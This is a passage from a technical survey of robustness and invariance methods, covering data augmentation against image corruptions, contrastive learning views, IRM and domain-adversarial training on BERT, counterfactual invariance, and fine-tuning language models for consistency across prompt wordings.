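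Training on more distortions didn't solve this. Two other networks, trained on eight distortions at once, reached high accuracy on all eight. They scored only 11 to 14% on the one type of noise missing from their training, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

The strength of the noise may explain part of the failure. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, point out that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise than theirs. They took a network already trained on clean images and trained it further, adding random noise to half of each batch and tuning the strength of the noise. This improved results on ImageNet-C, a test with 15 corruptions such as blur, fog and compression, including kinds that the network hadn't trained on. So training on one kind of noise can help with other corruptions,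 at least when the noise is mild and the network keeps seeing clean images.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked when such transfer happens. They described each transformation $t$ by how it moves an image's representation on average:

$$g(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\Phi(t(x)) - \Phi(x)\big].$$

The distance from a set of augmentations to a type of corruption is the distance from the corruption's average $g$ to the nearest sampled augmentation. This measure uses the nearest augmentation rather than the average because a few similar examples are enough for a network to learn from. In a test that trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels), error on the noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

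Mintun and colleagues combined nine simple transformations into 512 augmentation schemes and trained a network with each. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a network's error on the corruption and the distance between its training augmentations and that corruption was above 0.6. The similarity between an augmentation and a corruption isn't always obvious from their names. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image resembles motion blur and protects against it. Removing the exact test corruptions from the training set therefore doesn't make a test fair.

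They then built a second benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table gives the reduction in error, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of transformations) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
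| AugMix (blends of several transformed copies) | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment (distortions made inside another network) | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian loses most of its advantage on the new corruptions. Five robust models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new test isn't simply harder for every model. The last two rows and the adversarial noise come from networks with different training settings, so comparisons between rows are less exact.

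The table also suggests that the best response to the coverage problem is to use a wider mix of transformations. Broad schemes such as AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half of their gains. Mintun and colleagues found that adding many dissimilar transformations does little harm as long as a similar one is also present. A wide mix is more likely to include a transformation similar to a corruption encountered later. Even so, the strongest combination reduced error on one of the new corruptions by 31 points and on another by only about 2.

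*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness to corruptions. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large image collections from the web already contain blur, noise and compression errors. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure during training rather than robustness to new corruptions, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found for sketches and paintings.

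Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The standard deviation of accuracy across models was about 27 points, compared with about 10 on older tests. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, whereas in 2018 people had been more robust than networks on most distortions.

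This result weakens the most pessimistic reading of Geirhos and colleagues. Some large models handle distortions that were probably absent from their training data, so robustness can extend beyond near copies of that data. But models vary widely, so large-scale training doesn't guarantee this robustness.

### Features that the next task needs

The opposite failure is to remove information that matters. SimCLR applies its contrastive loss to $z$, the output of a projection head, whose input is the vector $h$. Chen and colleagues added random rotation to the training transformations and tested whether a classifier could tell which of four angles had been used. It was right 67.6% of the time from $h$ but only 25.6% from $z$, almost exactly chance. Keeping $h$ and discarding the head therefore preserves some of the information that the contrastive loss would otherwise erase.

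Whether losing such information is harmful depends on the task. In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) made videos in which a handwritten digit moves across a photograph. They paired a series of frames from each video with a later frame, which they altered so that the two shared only certain features. They trained a representation on these pairs, froze it and tested it on three tasks.

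| Shared by both versions | Error on the digit | Error on the background | Error in locating the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

Guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90%, so a representation that was good for one task was nearly useless for another. The last row is more surprising, because the digit was the same in both versions and nothing in the training required the network to ignore it. The background was enough to match the pairs, so the network learned little else, which shows that a contrastive loss can lose a feature the designer meant to keep.

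Tian and colleagues conclude that the two versions of an image should share the information the task needs and as little else as possible. They therefore choose the versions to suit the task, using 5,000 labeled images to learn how to split each image's color information into two versions that both still reveal the label. Learning the split raised accuracy from 81.5% to 86.0% when they started from ordinary red, green and blue channels, but by only 0.4 points when they started from a color system that separates brightness from color. The method also requires knowing the task in advance, which is difficult for a general-purpose model.

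In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid choosing which transformations a representation should ignore. When they added rotation to the transformations used by MoCo, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, accuracy at recognizing an image's rotation fell from 61.1% to 43.3%, and accuracy at recognizing objects fell from 81.0% to 79.4%.

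Their alternative, LooC, gives the network several output heads. One has to ignore every transformation, another has to ignore rotation but distinguish colors, and a third has to ignore color but distinguish rotations. To train the color head, LooC treats versions of an image with the same color change but different rotations as matching, and versions with other color changes as non-matching. The heads share the network beneath them, so it has to retain information about both color and rotation. With rotation included, LooC recognized rotations 65.2% of the time and objects 80.2%.

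Comparing separate heads also shows that color invariance can reduce accuracy. On iNaturalist, a set of photographs of 1,010 species, features from the fully invariant head gave 38.5% accuracy, and adding features from the color head raised this to 42.9%. On 100 ImageNet categories, the same addition gained only 1.2 points. Part of the improvement may come from having more features, but the larger gain on species makes sense because color often distinguishes a bird or a flower from its relatives.

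In the main comparison, accuracy on iNaturalist rose from 36.2% with MoCo to 44.0% with LooC, and to 46.1% when the classifier used all the heads together. This overstates LooC's advantage, because MoCo had fewer augmentations. When Xiao and colleagues gave MoCo the same augmentations and extra heads, it reached 43.4%, against 45.9% for LooC, so separate subspaces improved accuracy by 2.5 points.

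### Ignoring a change that alters the answer

In these examples, the invariance suits one task and harms another, but a network can also become too invariant for the task it was trained on. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied digit classifiers built to resist small changes to the pixels. One was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

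But a change of that size can turn one digit into another. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the limit, and for 88% of them at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. The classifier with the guarantee agreed with the judges on only 12% of the 50 images. On 100 images altered by a program, it agreed with them on 63% but gave the original label for 96%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when the edit had changed the digit.

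Ordinary test data don't expose this because the test digits are clean and well separated, so a classifier can ignore large changes without losing accuracy on them. The harm also extended to larger changes than the protection did. Networks trained to resist changes of 0.3 had very little protection against changes of 0.4, but networks trained with a limit of only 0.2 were worse than an undefended network at noticing meaningful changes of 0.3 or more.

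A more careful definition of "small change" would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a fully correct one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a distance measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, it could be used to classify a new image by finding its nearest labeled neighbor. Similarly, a perfect test of whether two prompts deserve the same answer would solve much of the problem of answering them.

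Adding small rotations and shifts, which don't change a digit's identity, made the networks agree with people more often. Those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network. These experiments used chosen worst cases on a simple dataset, so they don't show how often the failure would occur in normal use. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) recommends contrastive learning as an effective strategy but warns that its augmentations must preserve the meaning of the concepts.

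### Rewordings that help and rewordings that mislead

The coverage results, like the earlier results on environments, suggest that a language model will improve more on rewordings that closely resemble the ones it was trained on. Suppose a model learns to treat "Select the most plausible cause" and "Choose the likeliest cause" alike. It should then improve on "Pick the most probable cause", but much less on "Slect teh most plausibel cause", because swapping synonyms has little in common with misspelling. Including a few examples of each kind of change in training may be enough, as it was with impulse noise.

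A researcher could test this by applying the distance measure of Mintun and colleagues to a language model's hidden states. If the gains were equally large for near and distant rewordings, the prediction would be wrong. The relation between distance and gain may well be weaker than it was for small vision networks, since the pretraining data of language models already includes many styles and spelling errors.

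The results on wrong invariances suggest that training a model to ignore tone, order or format will hurt performance wherever these features carry meaning. The prompts in each pair below differ mainly in one such feature but call for different answers.

| Feature | One prompt | A similar prompt | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | "lol my boss is going to kill me, what do I do" | "My boss is going to kill me. Please help, what do I do?" | A joke about work becomes a possible threat to someone's life |
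| Order | "Write a script that backs up the folder, then empties it." | "Write a script that empties the folder, then backs it up." | The second script loses the files |
| Format | "Give me three facts about polish." | "Give me three facts about Polish." | A product for shoes or nails becomes a language |

A paraphrase generator that treats tone, clause order or capital letters as irrelevant could label two prompts as matches even when those differences change the correct answer. A model trained on such pairs would score well for stability on benchmarks that only reword questions without changing their answers. Detecting the harm requires a second test set of similar pairs whose correct answers differ.

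Correct answers in the training data offer some protection. If each script appears with its own correct code, ordinary fine-tuning penalizes a model that confuses the two. A consistency loss on unlabeled prompts lacks this check, so it depends entirely on the designer's judgment about which prompts mean the same thing.

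## First attempts to carry the methods over to language models

When researchers first applied invariance methods to pretrained language models, they treated different sources of text, such as tweets, patents and product reviews, as the environments. These sources have different vocabularies and purposes, and a model trained on some of them may do worse on the others. This early work did not involve prompts, since most of the models were classifiers that received only the text to be classified.

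### Domain-adversarial training of pretrained transformers

BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, are transformers, the type of network used in current language models. In pretraining, they learn to predict hidden words in a text. Researchers then add a small output layer and fine-tune them for a task.

Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, tested whether gradient reversal helps such models on a source without labels. They used positive and negative reviews from four Amazon product categories, and rumor and non-rumor tweets about five news events. Each time, they held out one category or event, trained on labeled text from the rest, and gave the domain classifier unlabeled text from the held-out source. The table shows averages over the held-out sources. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are rumors with the share of rumors that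 the model flags.

| Model | Sentiment accuracy | Rumor F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 89.5 | 62.3 |
| with gradient reversal at layer 3 | 89.6 | 61.7 |
| with gradient reversal at layer 6 (the last) | 89.3 | 61.4 |
| BERT | 91.0 | 63.3 |
| with gradient reversal at layer 4 | 90.8 | 62.8 |
| with gradient reversal at layer 12 (the last) | 90.6 | 62.5 |

The differences are all below one point, and only one favors gradient reversal. Yet the training did change the representations. For one held-out news event, the vectors became less spread out and performance dropped slightly.

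Wright and Augenstein conclude that large pretrained transformers are already fairly robust across domains, although their representations still differ by domain. They also trained separate classifiers for each product category. The DistilBERT classifiers agreed with one another much more than the small convolutional networks did. They argue that this is because pretraining leaves the final representations little room to change.

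The experiment was a mild test because the domain loss had a weight of only 0.003. Every product category also had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the theorem about label proportions implied no minimum error on the sentiment task.

Most later results were no better. In *UDALM* (2021), domain-adversarial BERT did worse than a model trained on the source domain alone. The adversarial model grouped source and target texts tightly together but distorted the rest of the representation. The survey *On the Domain Adaptation and Generalization of Pretrained Language Models* (2022) cites two studies in which a related adversarial method made BERT lose what it had learned in pretraining. By contrast, *Domain Adversarial Fine-Tuning as an Effective Regularizer* (2020) used gradient reversal to limit overfitting in BERT and XLNet, another pretrained transformer.

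Results on broader benchmarks were also negative. *WILDS* (2020) includes a dataset of Amazon reviews that treats each reviewer as an environment and measures accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. ERM scored 53.8%, CORAL 52.9% and IRM 52.4%. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added unlabeled data and tested domain-invariant methods alongside several others. The only clear successes were on two image datasets.

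### The IRM penalty on BERT

*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tested IRM on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the first experiment, an artificial task on strings of letters, IRM got every test case right and ERM got every one wrong.

They then fine-tuned BERT on real sentence pairs, each prefixed with a marker that usually indicated the correct label. When the marker was always wrong at test time, ERM scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5%, while a model trained without markers scored 88.9%. BERT had learned enough about the sentences that the ERM model didn't rely entirely on the marker, so IRM had less to correct.

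IRM's gains were smaller when the shortcut was already present in the data, such as negation words in sentences labeled as contradictions. IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1% on examples where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label, but lowered it from 84.5% to 82.6% on examples without the shortcut. Results varied widely with the random seed, and some runs with smaller training sets fell to near-chance accuracy. IRM did no better than ERM on two outside test sets, probably because their shortcuts differed from those exposed by the training environments.

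### Output heads that take turns

Another way to pursue the IRM goal is to drop the penalty and change the order of training. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, gave each of $n$ environments its own output rule $w_e$. All environments share the same prediction, which averages the outputs of these rules:

$$\bar w(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} w_e(z), \qquad z = \Phi(x).$$

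Each environment is a player in a game and can change only its own rule. The game is in equilibrium when no player can reduce the error in its environment by doing so. For any other output rule $v$, player $e$ could replace $w_e$ with

$$n\,v - \sum_{q\neq e} w_q,$$

which would make the average equal to $v$. At equilibrium this can't reduce the error, so $\bar w$ is at least as good as $v$ in environment $e$. The same holds for every player and every $v$, so $\bar w$ is optimal in all environments, which is the definition of an invariant predictor. The proof requires only that sums and multiples of output rules are also available as output rules.

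Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, adapted this game to language models. The main body of the network plays the part of $\Phi$, and each environment has its own language modeling head, the final part that scores every possible word. For each batch, the procedure takes text from one environment, hides some words, and averages the scores of all the heads:

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{e=1}^n w_e(\Phi(x))\Big).$$

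It computes the loss of this combined prediction, but updates only the body and the current environment's head. It then does the same for the next environment.

Suppose a model has to fill the gap in "___ is the best doctor". "He" is more common in such sentences in one environment, and "she" is more common in the other. If the first head scores "he" 2 and "she" 0, and the second head does the reverse, both words average 1 and get the same probability. If the sentence continues "she is great", both heads should score "she" higher, and so "she" also has the higher average.

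The theorem describes the equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. Peyrard and colleagues also changed the original algorithm to update the body with every batch, because this was more stable.

### Tests on noise, gender and new sources

Peyrard and colleagues continued the training of DistilBERT, which has 67 million parameters, and RoBERTa, an improved BERT whose base version has about 125 million. They ran three experiments:

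- **Noise.** One environment had 60,000 clean Wikipedia articles and the other had 60,000 articles with all their HTML code. The test used clean text.
- **Gender.** One environment had ordinary Wikipedia text, and the other had text in which "he" and "she", "king" and "queen" and similar pairs were swapped. The test hid such words and measured how strongly the model preferred one of the pair, from 0 (no preference) to 1.
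- **New sources.** The environments were 11 parts of the Pile, a large text collection, including patents and YouTube subtitles. The test covered these and unseen parts, such as emails and medical papers.

The first and third experiments measure perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely words that remain as options for each gap. The table gives the results for DistilBERT, and lower is better throughout. The results in the gender column come from data with four times as much ordinary text as swapped text.

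| Training | Noise | Gender | Pile, training sources | Pile, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.71 | 0.372 | 26.02 | 31.52 |
| Separate heads, each predicting alone | 4.65 | 0.363 | 22.73 | 31.16 |
| Averaged heads, all updated on every batch | 4.66 | 0.322 | 22.31 | 32.80 |
| Invariant language modeling | 4.43 | 0.309 | 20.25 | 30.32 |

Invariant language modeling did best in every column, but some of the gains are small. DistilBERT's perplexity on clean Wikipedia text was 14.43 before any of this training, so ordinary training accounted for most of the improvement. The gender score started at 0.39, which corresponds to giving one word of a pair 85% of their combined probability. A score of 0.309 corresponds to giving it between 81 and 82%.

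Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of taking turns. Taking turns helped with noise and on new sources. In the gender experiment, averaging the heads accounted for most of the gain, and with RoBERTa the two methods were nearly tied at 0.291 and 0.290.

Peyrard and colleagues emphasize that their method doesn't need equal amounts of ordinary and swapped text. With the four-to-one mixture, it did about as well on DistilBERT as ordinary training did with equal amounts (0.309 against 0.308), but it did worse on RoBERTa (0.290 against 0.259).

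The Pile results are harder to attribute to invariance. Perplexity fell by 22% on the training sources but by only 4% on new ones. An invariant predictor usually loses some accuracy on the training environments, so the larger gain there suggests that the extra heads also helped the model fit its training data. The average score on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, rose only from 72.1 to 72.5.

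Another experiment used English and Farsi Wikipedia as the two environments. The perplexity of a multilingual model fell from 14.56 to 6.44, although the two languages share almost no words. Peyrard and colleagues suggest that the model's body may have learned to recognize the language and treat each one separately. A model trained on several templates could use the same loophole by recognizing each template, as noted earlier for the IRM constraint.

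### IRM on newer and larger models

Peyrard and colleagues thought much larger models might behave differently, and there is still little evidence on this. According to *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026), nobody had adapted IRM and its relatives to models that generate text word by word and are fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The paper proposes a method for this setting. Because reasoning datasets don't come divided into suitable environments, the paper constructs sets of problems with the same logical structure.

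The most favorable recent results for IRM come from a small model. In its text classification experiments, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* froze DistilBERT and trained only a linear layer on top. One experiment predicted people's professions from short biographies. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% and 80% of cases in the training environments, and in none at test time. IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43% to 79%.

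Another experiment inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. Misleading names lowered ERM's accuracy by 18.6 points. A strong IRM penalty reduced this drop to 4.9 points, partly because opposite effects in the two classes canceled. It also lowered overall accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. A weaker penalty gave an overall accuracy of 74.5%, but misleading names still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points. The names may have carried meaning from pretraining, which would make them harder to ignore without losing useful information.

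These gains are much larger than those Dranker and colleagues found on natural shortcuts. The training environments exposed a stronger shortcut, and a linear layer has fewer ways than a whole network to satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut. The paper leaves fully fine-tuned models to future work, so its results don't show how IRM would affect a language model trained in the usual way.

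### Whether to match overall or within each answer

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) that the choice between overall and class-wise matching depends on how the data was generated. They matched the model's outputs instead of its internal vectors.

Let $X$ be a text, $Y$ its label and $Z$ an attribute that shouldn't affect the prediction. $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been if the attribute had had the value $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

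$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad\text{for all } z, z'.$$

This is pairwise invariance of the output. Most datasets contain only one version of each text, so it can't be checked directly during training. But a counterfactually invariant predictor has a statistical property that can be measured in ordinary data and enforced with a penalty.

**The text causes the label.** Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, and a prediction of their vote shouldn't depend on whether the review is positive or negative. Suppose half of the positive and half of the negative reviews are detailed. Books get more positive reviews than other products, and their buyers also click "helpful" more often. Suppose that, as a result, 90% of detailed positive reviews and 50% of plain positive ones count as helpful, compared with 50% of detailed negative reviews and 10% of plain negative ones.

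A predictor that uses only detail labels half of each group "helpful", so its outputs match overall but differ within the helpful class, where $0.9/(0.9+0.5) = 64\%$ of positive reviews are detailed, compared with $0.5/(0.5+0.1) = 83\%$ of negative ones. A penalty for differences within each class would therefore push training away from a predictor that already ignores sentiment.

**The label causes the text.** A film critic forms an opinion and then writes a review. The task is to predict that opinion from the review, regardless of the film's genre. Suppose 80% of romance reviews but only 40% of horror reviews are favorable, and words of praise appear in 90% of favorable and 10% of unfavorable reviews in both genres. Within each class, a predictor that looks only for praise has the same distribution of outputs for both genres. Overall, it predicts "favorable" for 74% of romance reviews and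 42% of horror reviews, so the harmful penalty here would be the one on overall differences between genres, rather than the one on differences within each class.

In the first case, the right kind of matching also depends on the source of the correlation. If a common cause links the attribute to the label, as the type of product does here, the outputs should match overall. If the link comes only from which reviews got into the dataset, and the attribute adds nothing else useful, the outputs should match within each class.

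Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with both penalties. In one test, the label caused the text, and they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal. Reversing that signal changed only 1.4% of predicted labels under within-class matching, which had little effect on accuracy. Under overall matching, it changed at least 2.8%, and accuracy was much worse. In another test where the label caused the text, overall matching made the model more sensitive to the attribute it was supposed to ignore. Neither penalty guarantees invariance for individual texts.

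### Where prompt templates belong

A prompt template is a value of $Z$, since it changes the text but shouldn't change the answer. In ordinary question answering the text causes the label, because the question determines the correct answer. In some datasets the label causes the text. For example, annotators for MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, received a label such as "contradiction" and wrote a sentence to fit it, and inserting the pair into a template afterwards doesn't change that. This classification is an inference, since Veitch and colleagues didn't study templates and thought it unclear how their theory would extend to question answering.

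The distinction matters only if templates and answers are correlated. If every item appears in every template, the designer can compare the versions of an item directly and needs neither penalty.

Logs of real prompts are more difficult because content and style may be correlated, for example if programmers write tersely. This breaks an assumption of the theory, and Veitch and colleagues warn that matching then discards more information than necessary. In the earlier example of terse and chatty prompts about code, a perfect classifier is possible only with matching within each class. Matching within each class is therefore safer for questions with one clear answer, even though the text causes the label.

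### Reward models and generated answers

Since 2025, researchers have applied counterfactual invariance to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models often favor long answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) sorts answers into bins by length and uses the maximum mean discrepancy to penalize differences between the bins' distributions of representations. Because this is overall matching, the penalty could also remove part of a justified preference if longer answers to some questions really are better. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead separates the representation into causal and non-causal parts, and reports rewards that depend much less on length.

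In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied answers generated by a larger model, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender mentioned, and labeled whether the difference should affect the answer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on the pairs where it shouldn't. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but also increased the differences between the groups, partly because the reward model's scores also depended on the group named in the prompt.

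One remedy penalized differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It worked well on multiple-choice tests but much less well on open-ended answers. In those, the model still inserted short demographic phrases, and the two answers diverged as they grew longer.

The best results on open-ended answers came from comparing average rewards. Let $y$ and $y'$ be answers to the paired prompts $x$ and $x'$, let $r$ be the reward, and let $\tau$ swap the demographic words in an answer. The penalty is

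$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2.$$

Within each bracket, the reward model scores both sets of answers under the same prompt, so scoring everything higher under one prompt doesn't create a false difference. The penalty allows harmless differences in wording, but it compares only average scores, so two sets of answers with different faults could still avoid it.

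All the remedies slowed the growth of bias during reinforcement learning, but none prevented it. The model was more even-handed but less helpful before reinforcement learning.

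## Methods for fine-tuning language models to ignore prompt wording

Since 2024, researchers have published several methods for fine-tuning a language model to answer the same way however users word a request. Some only vary the prompts in the training data. Others add a loss that compares the model's answers, or its internal vectors, for two wordings of the same request. Researchers report gains for all of these methods, but the gains depend heavily on the baseline. A model trained on 400 wordings should beat one trained on a single wording, whatever else the method does. The gains also depend on the test prompts, because a model trained on paraphrases should handle new paraphrases better than typos.

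### Training on many wordings

The simplest method is data augmentation applied to prompts. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) had ten language models write prompts for each task, half of them after seeing human-written examples. They split the prompts at random into 400 for training and 50 for testing. Fine-tuning uses the ordinary loss and switches to a newly drawn training prompt every few steps.

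They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B this way on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. Average accuracy on the 50 test prompts was 87.6%, compared with 83.3% for the best baseline, and the standard deviation across prompts was 1.6 points instead of 3.6. About ten training prompts usually gave most of the benefit. The 87.6% average uses the best number of steps per prompt for each benchmark, but using the same number for every benchmark still gives 87.5%.

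Each fine-tuned baseline was trained on a single prompt. Some of these prompts came from a search for the most accurate or most robust wording, so the result shows that training on varied prompts works better than training on even a well-chosen one, but not that this way of scheduling the prompts is better than any other. The test prompts were new wordings from the same pool as the training prompts. Dwork and colleagues studied this favorable case, in which new domains come from the same collection as the old ones.

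The PAFT model also finished its answers more than three times as fast as the other fine-tuned models, because it wrote less. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a better grasp of the task. The other models may instead have added stray text under unfamiliar prompts, and an automatic scorer can count such text as an error.

*Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles* (Ngweta, Kate and colleagues, 2025) varies the prompt format without changing the model's weights. Prompts often include a few solved examples, normally all in the same layout. The paper's method, Mixture of Formats, uses a different layout for each of five examples, and the prompt also includes an instruction for the model to rewrite each example in yet another layout. The paper cites invariant risk minimization and the critique by Kamath and colleagues as inspiration. But the method has no penalty and doesn't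 compare environments, so it is more like plain data augmentation in vision.

The tests used ten versions of each prompt on 16 datasets. On one dataset, the new prompts raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy with the worst version from 24.8% to 46.4% but hardly changed its accuracy with the best. On another, accuracy rose from 13.9% to 71.2% with the worst version and from 22.9% to 79.5% with the best. The gap between them stayed at eight or nine points, so the new prompts made the model much better at the task but not much less sensitive to format. In a few cases, the baseline prompts did better. The baseline prompts had a single layout and didn't ask for rewriting, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of the extra instruction. The same generator supplied the layouts for every test.

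### Penalizing different answers

Training on varied prompts still scores each answer separately. *Position* (2026) argues that many desirable properties of language models are relations between several outputs, and that training should target these relations directly, for instance by adding a consistency term.

Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, had already tried this for voice assistants. Their model identifies what a user wants, called the intent, and picks out details such as the time and date, called slots. They altered requests with synonyms, paraphrases and words that sound alike. For example, "give me more lite" became "give mi moore lite", which the fine-tuned model labeled as an email query about a person named Mi Moore.

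Their method, PPCL, trains on each original request together with one altered copy. Let $p_c$ and $p_p$ be the model's probabilities for the next piece of the answer under the clean and the perturbed request, and let $y$ be the correct answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(p_c, y) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}(p_p, y) + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{JS}(p_c, p_p).$$

The two cross-entropy terms reward the correct answer under each wording, as multi-template training does. The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far both distributions lie from their average $m$:

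$$\mathrm{JS}(p_c,p_p) = \tfrac12\sum_k p_c(k)\ln\frac{p_c(k)}{m(k)} + \tfrac12\sum_k p_p(k)\ln\frac{p_p(k)}{m(k)}, \qquad m = \tfrac12(p_c+p_p).$$

It is 0 when the distributions are equal and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ when they don't overlap.

Take the request "create an alarm for today at ten am" and the paraphrase "set a reminder for today at ten am", a pair from the PPCL experiments. Suppose that the model gives "alarm" a probability of 0.8 and "calendar" 0.2 for the original, but 0.4 and 0.6 for the paraphrase. The average is 0.6 and 0.4, so

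$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12\Big(0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.6}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.4}\Big)+\tfrac12\Big(0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.6}+0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.4}\Big) \approx 0.09.$$

If "alarm" is correct, the cross-entropy terms are $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ and $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$, and the total loss with all weights at 1 is about 1.23. If the model instead gave "alarm" a probability of 0.2 under both wordings, the consistency term would be 0, but the total loss would rise to 3.22. The cross-entropy terms therefore keep the model from becoming consistently wrong.

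For the paraphrase, the cross-entropy gradient pushes up the score of "alarm" relative to "calendar" with a strength of 0.60, and the consistency term adds 0.10. For the original request, cross-entropy pushes the relative score up with a strength of 0.20, but the consistency term pushes it down with a strength of 0.08. Part of the consistency term's effect is therefore to reduce the model's confidence in an answer that was already correct.

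Qiang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7b, an older Meta model, on a public set of assistant requests. Replacing words with synonyms lowered intent accuracy from 89.2% to 76.8%, a relative drop of 13.9%. PPCL reduced the drop to 3.7%, recovering 73% of the loss. The table gives the recovery for each kind of change.

| Task and change | Consistency term, no answers for altered copies | Cross-entropy on altered copies | Cross-entropy on about 50,000 copies | PPCL |
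|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, sound-alikes | 5% | 46% | 45% | 47% |
| Intent, synonyms | 13% | 60% | 71% | 73% |
| Intent, paraphrases | 9% | 31% | 57% | 57% |
| Slots, sound-alikes | 19% | 55% | 51% | 62% |
| Slots, synonyms | 19% | 47% | 53% | 85% |
| Slots, paraphrases | 6% | 45% | 74% | 60% |

The fairest comparison is between PPCL and cross-entropy training on the altered copies, because both used the same 3,000 to 6,000 copies. Adding the consistency term raised the average recovery from 46% to 59% for intents and from 49% to 69% for slots. Most of the recovery still came from training on altered requests with their correct answers. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, cites PPCL as its inspiration but keeps only the varied templates, without the consistency term.

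Qiang and colleagues tested PPCL on the same three kinds of prompt change they trained it on, so the results don't show how it handles new kinds. They also tuned the three loss weights separately for each dataset.

Because the answers to two paraphrases can differ in length, PPCL averages the probabilities over all positions in each answer and then compares the averages. A weakness of this method is that it discards word order. A model that is certain of "Boston to Denver" under one wording and "Denver to Boston" under the other would have a consistency loss of zero.

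The alarm example also shows the danger of treating a meaningful difference as irrelevant. An alarm and a reminder aren't quite the same, and "calendar" is a sensible reading of the paraphrase. But the pair passed an automatic similarity filter, and the evaluation counted "calendar" as an error. Training on such pairs would make the model more consistent, but it would also teach the model to set alarms for people who want calendar entries.

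### Learning from a vote

PPCL needs correct answers for training. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model on the answer it gives most often across prompt templates. FixMatch similarly trains an image classifier on its own predictions, but selects them by confidence rather than by a vote.

For each item, the model answers under every available template. If more than half of the templates give the same answer, the method treats that answer as correct and trains the model to give it under all of them. Otherwise, it skips the item. An additional loss averages the probabilities from the templates with the most confident majority votes and pulls the other templates toward this average, using a divergence like those in the PPCL term.

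On the parking-ticket question from COPA, training on the majority vote would correct the model's answers with the three templates where it was wrong. On the question about the couple who got engaged, the model was right with only three of the seven templates, so the same method would train it to give the wrong answer with all seven.

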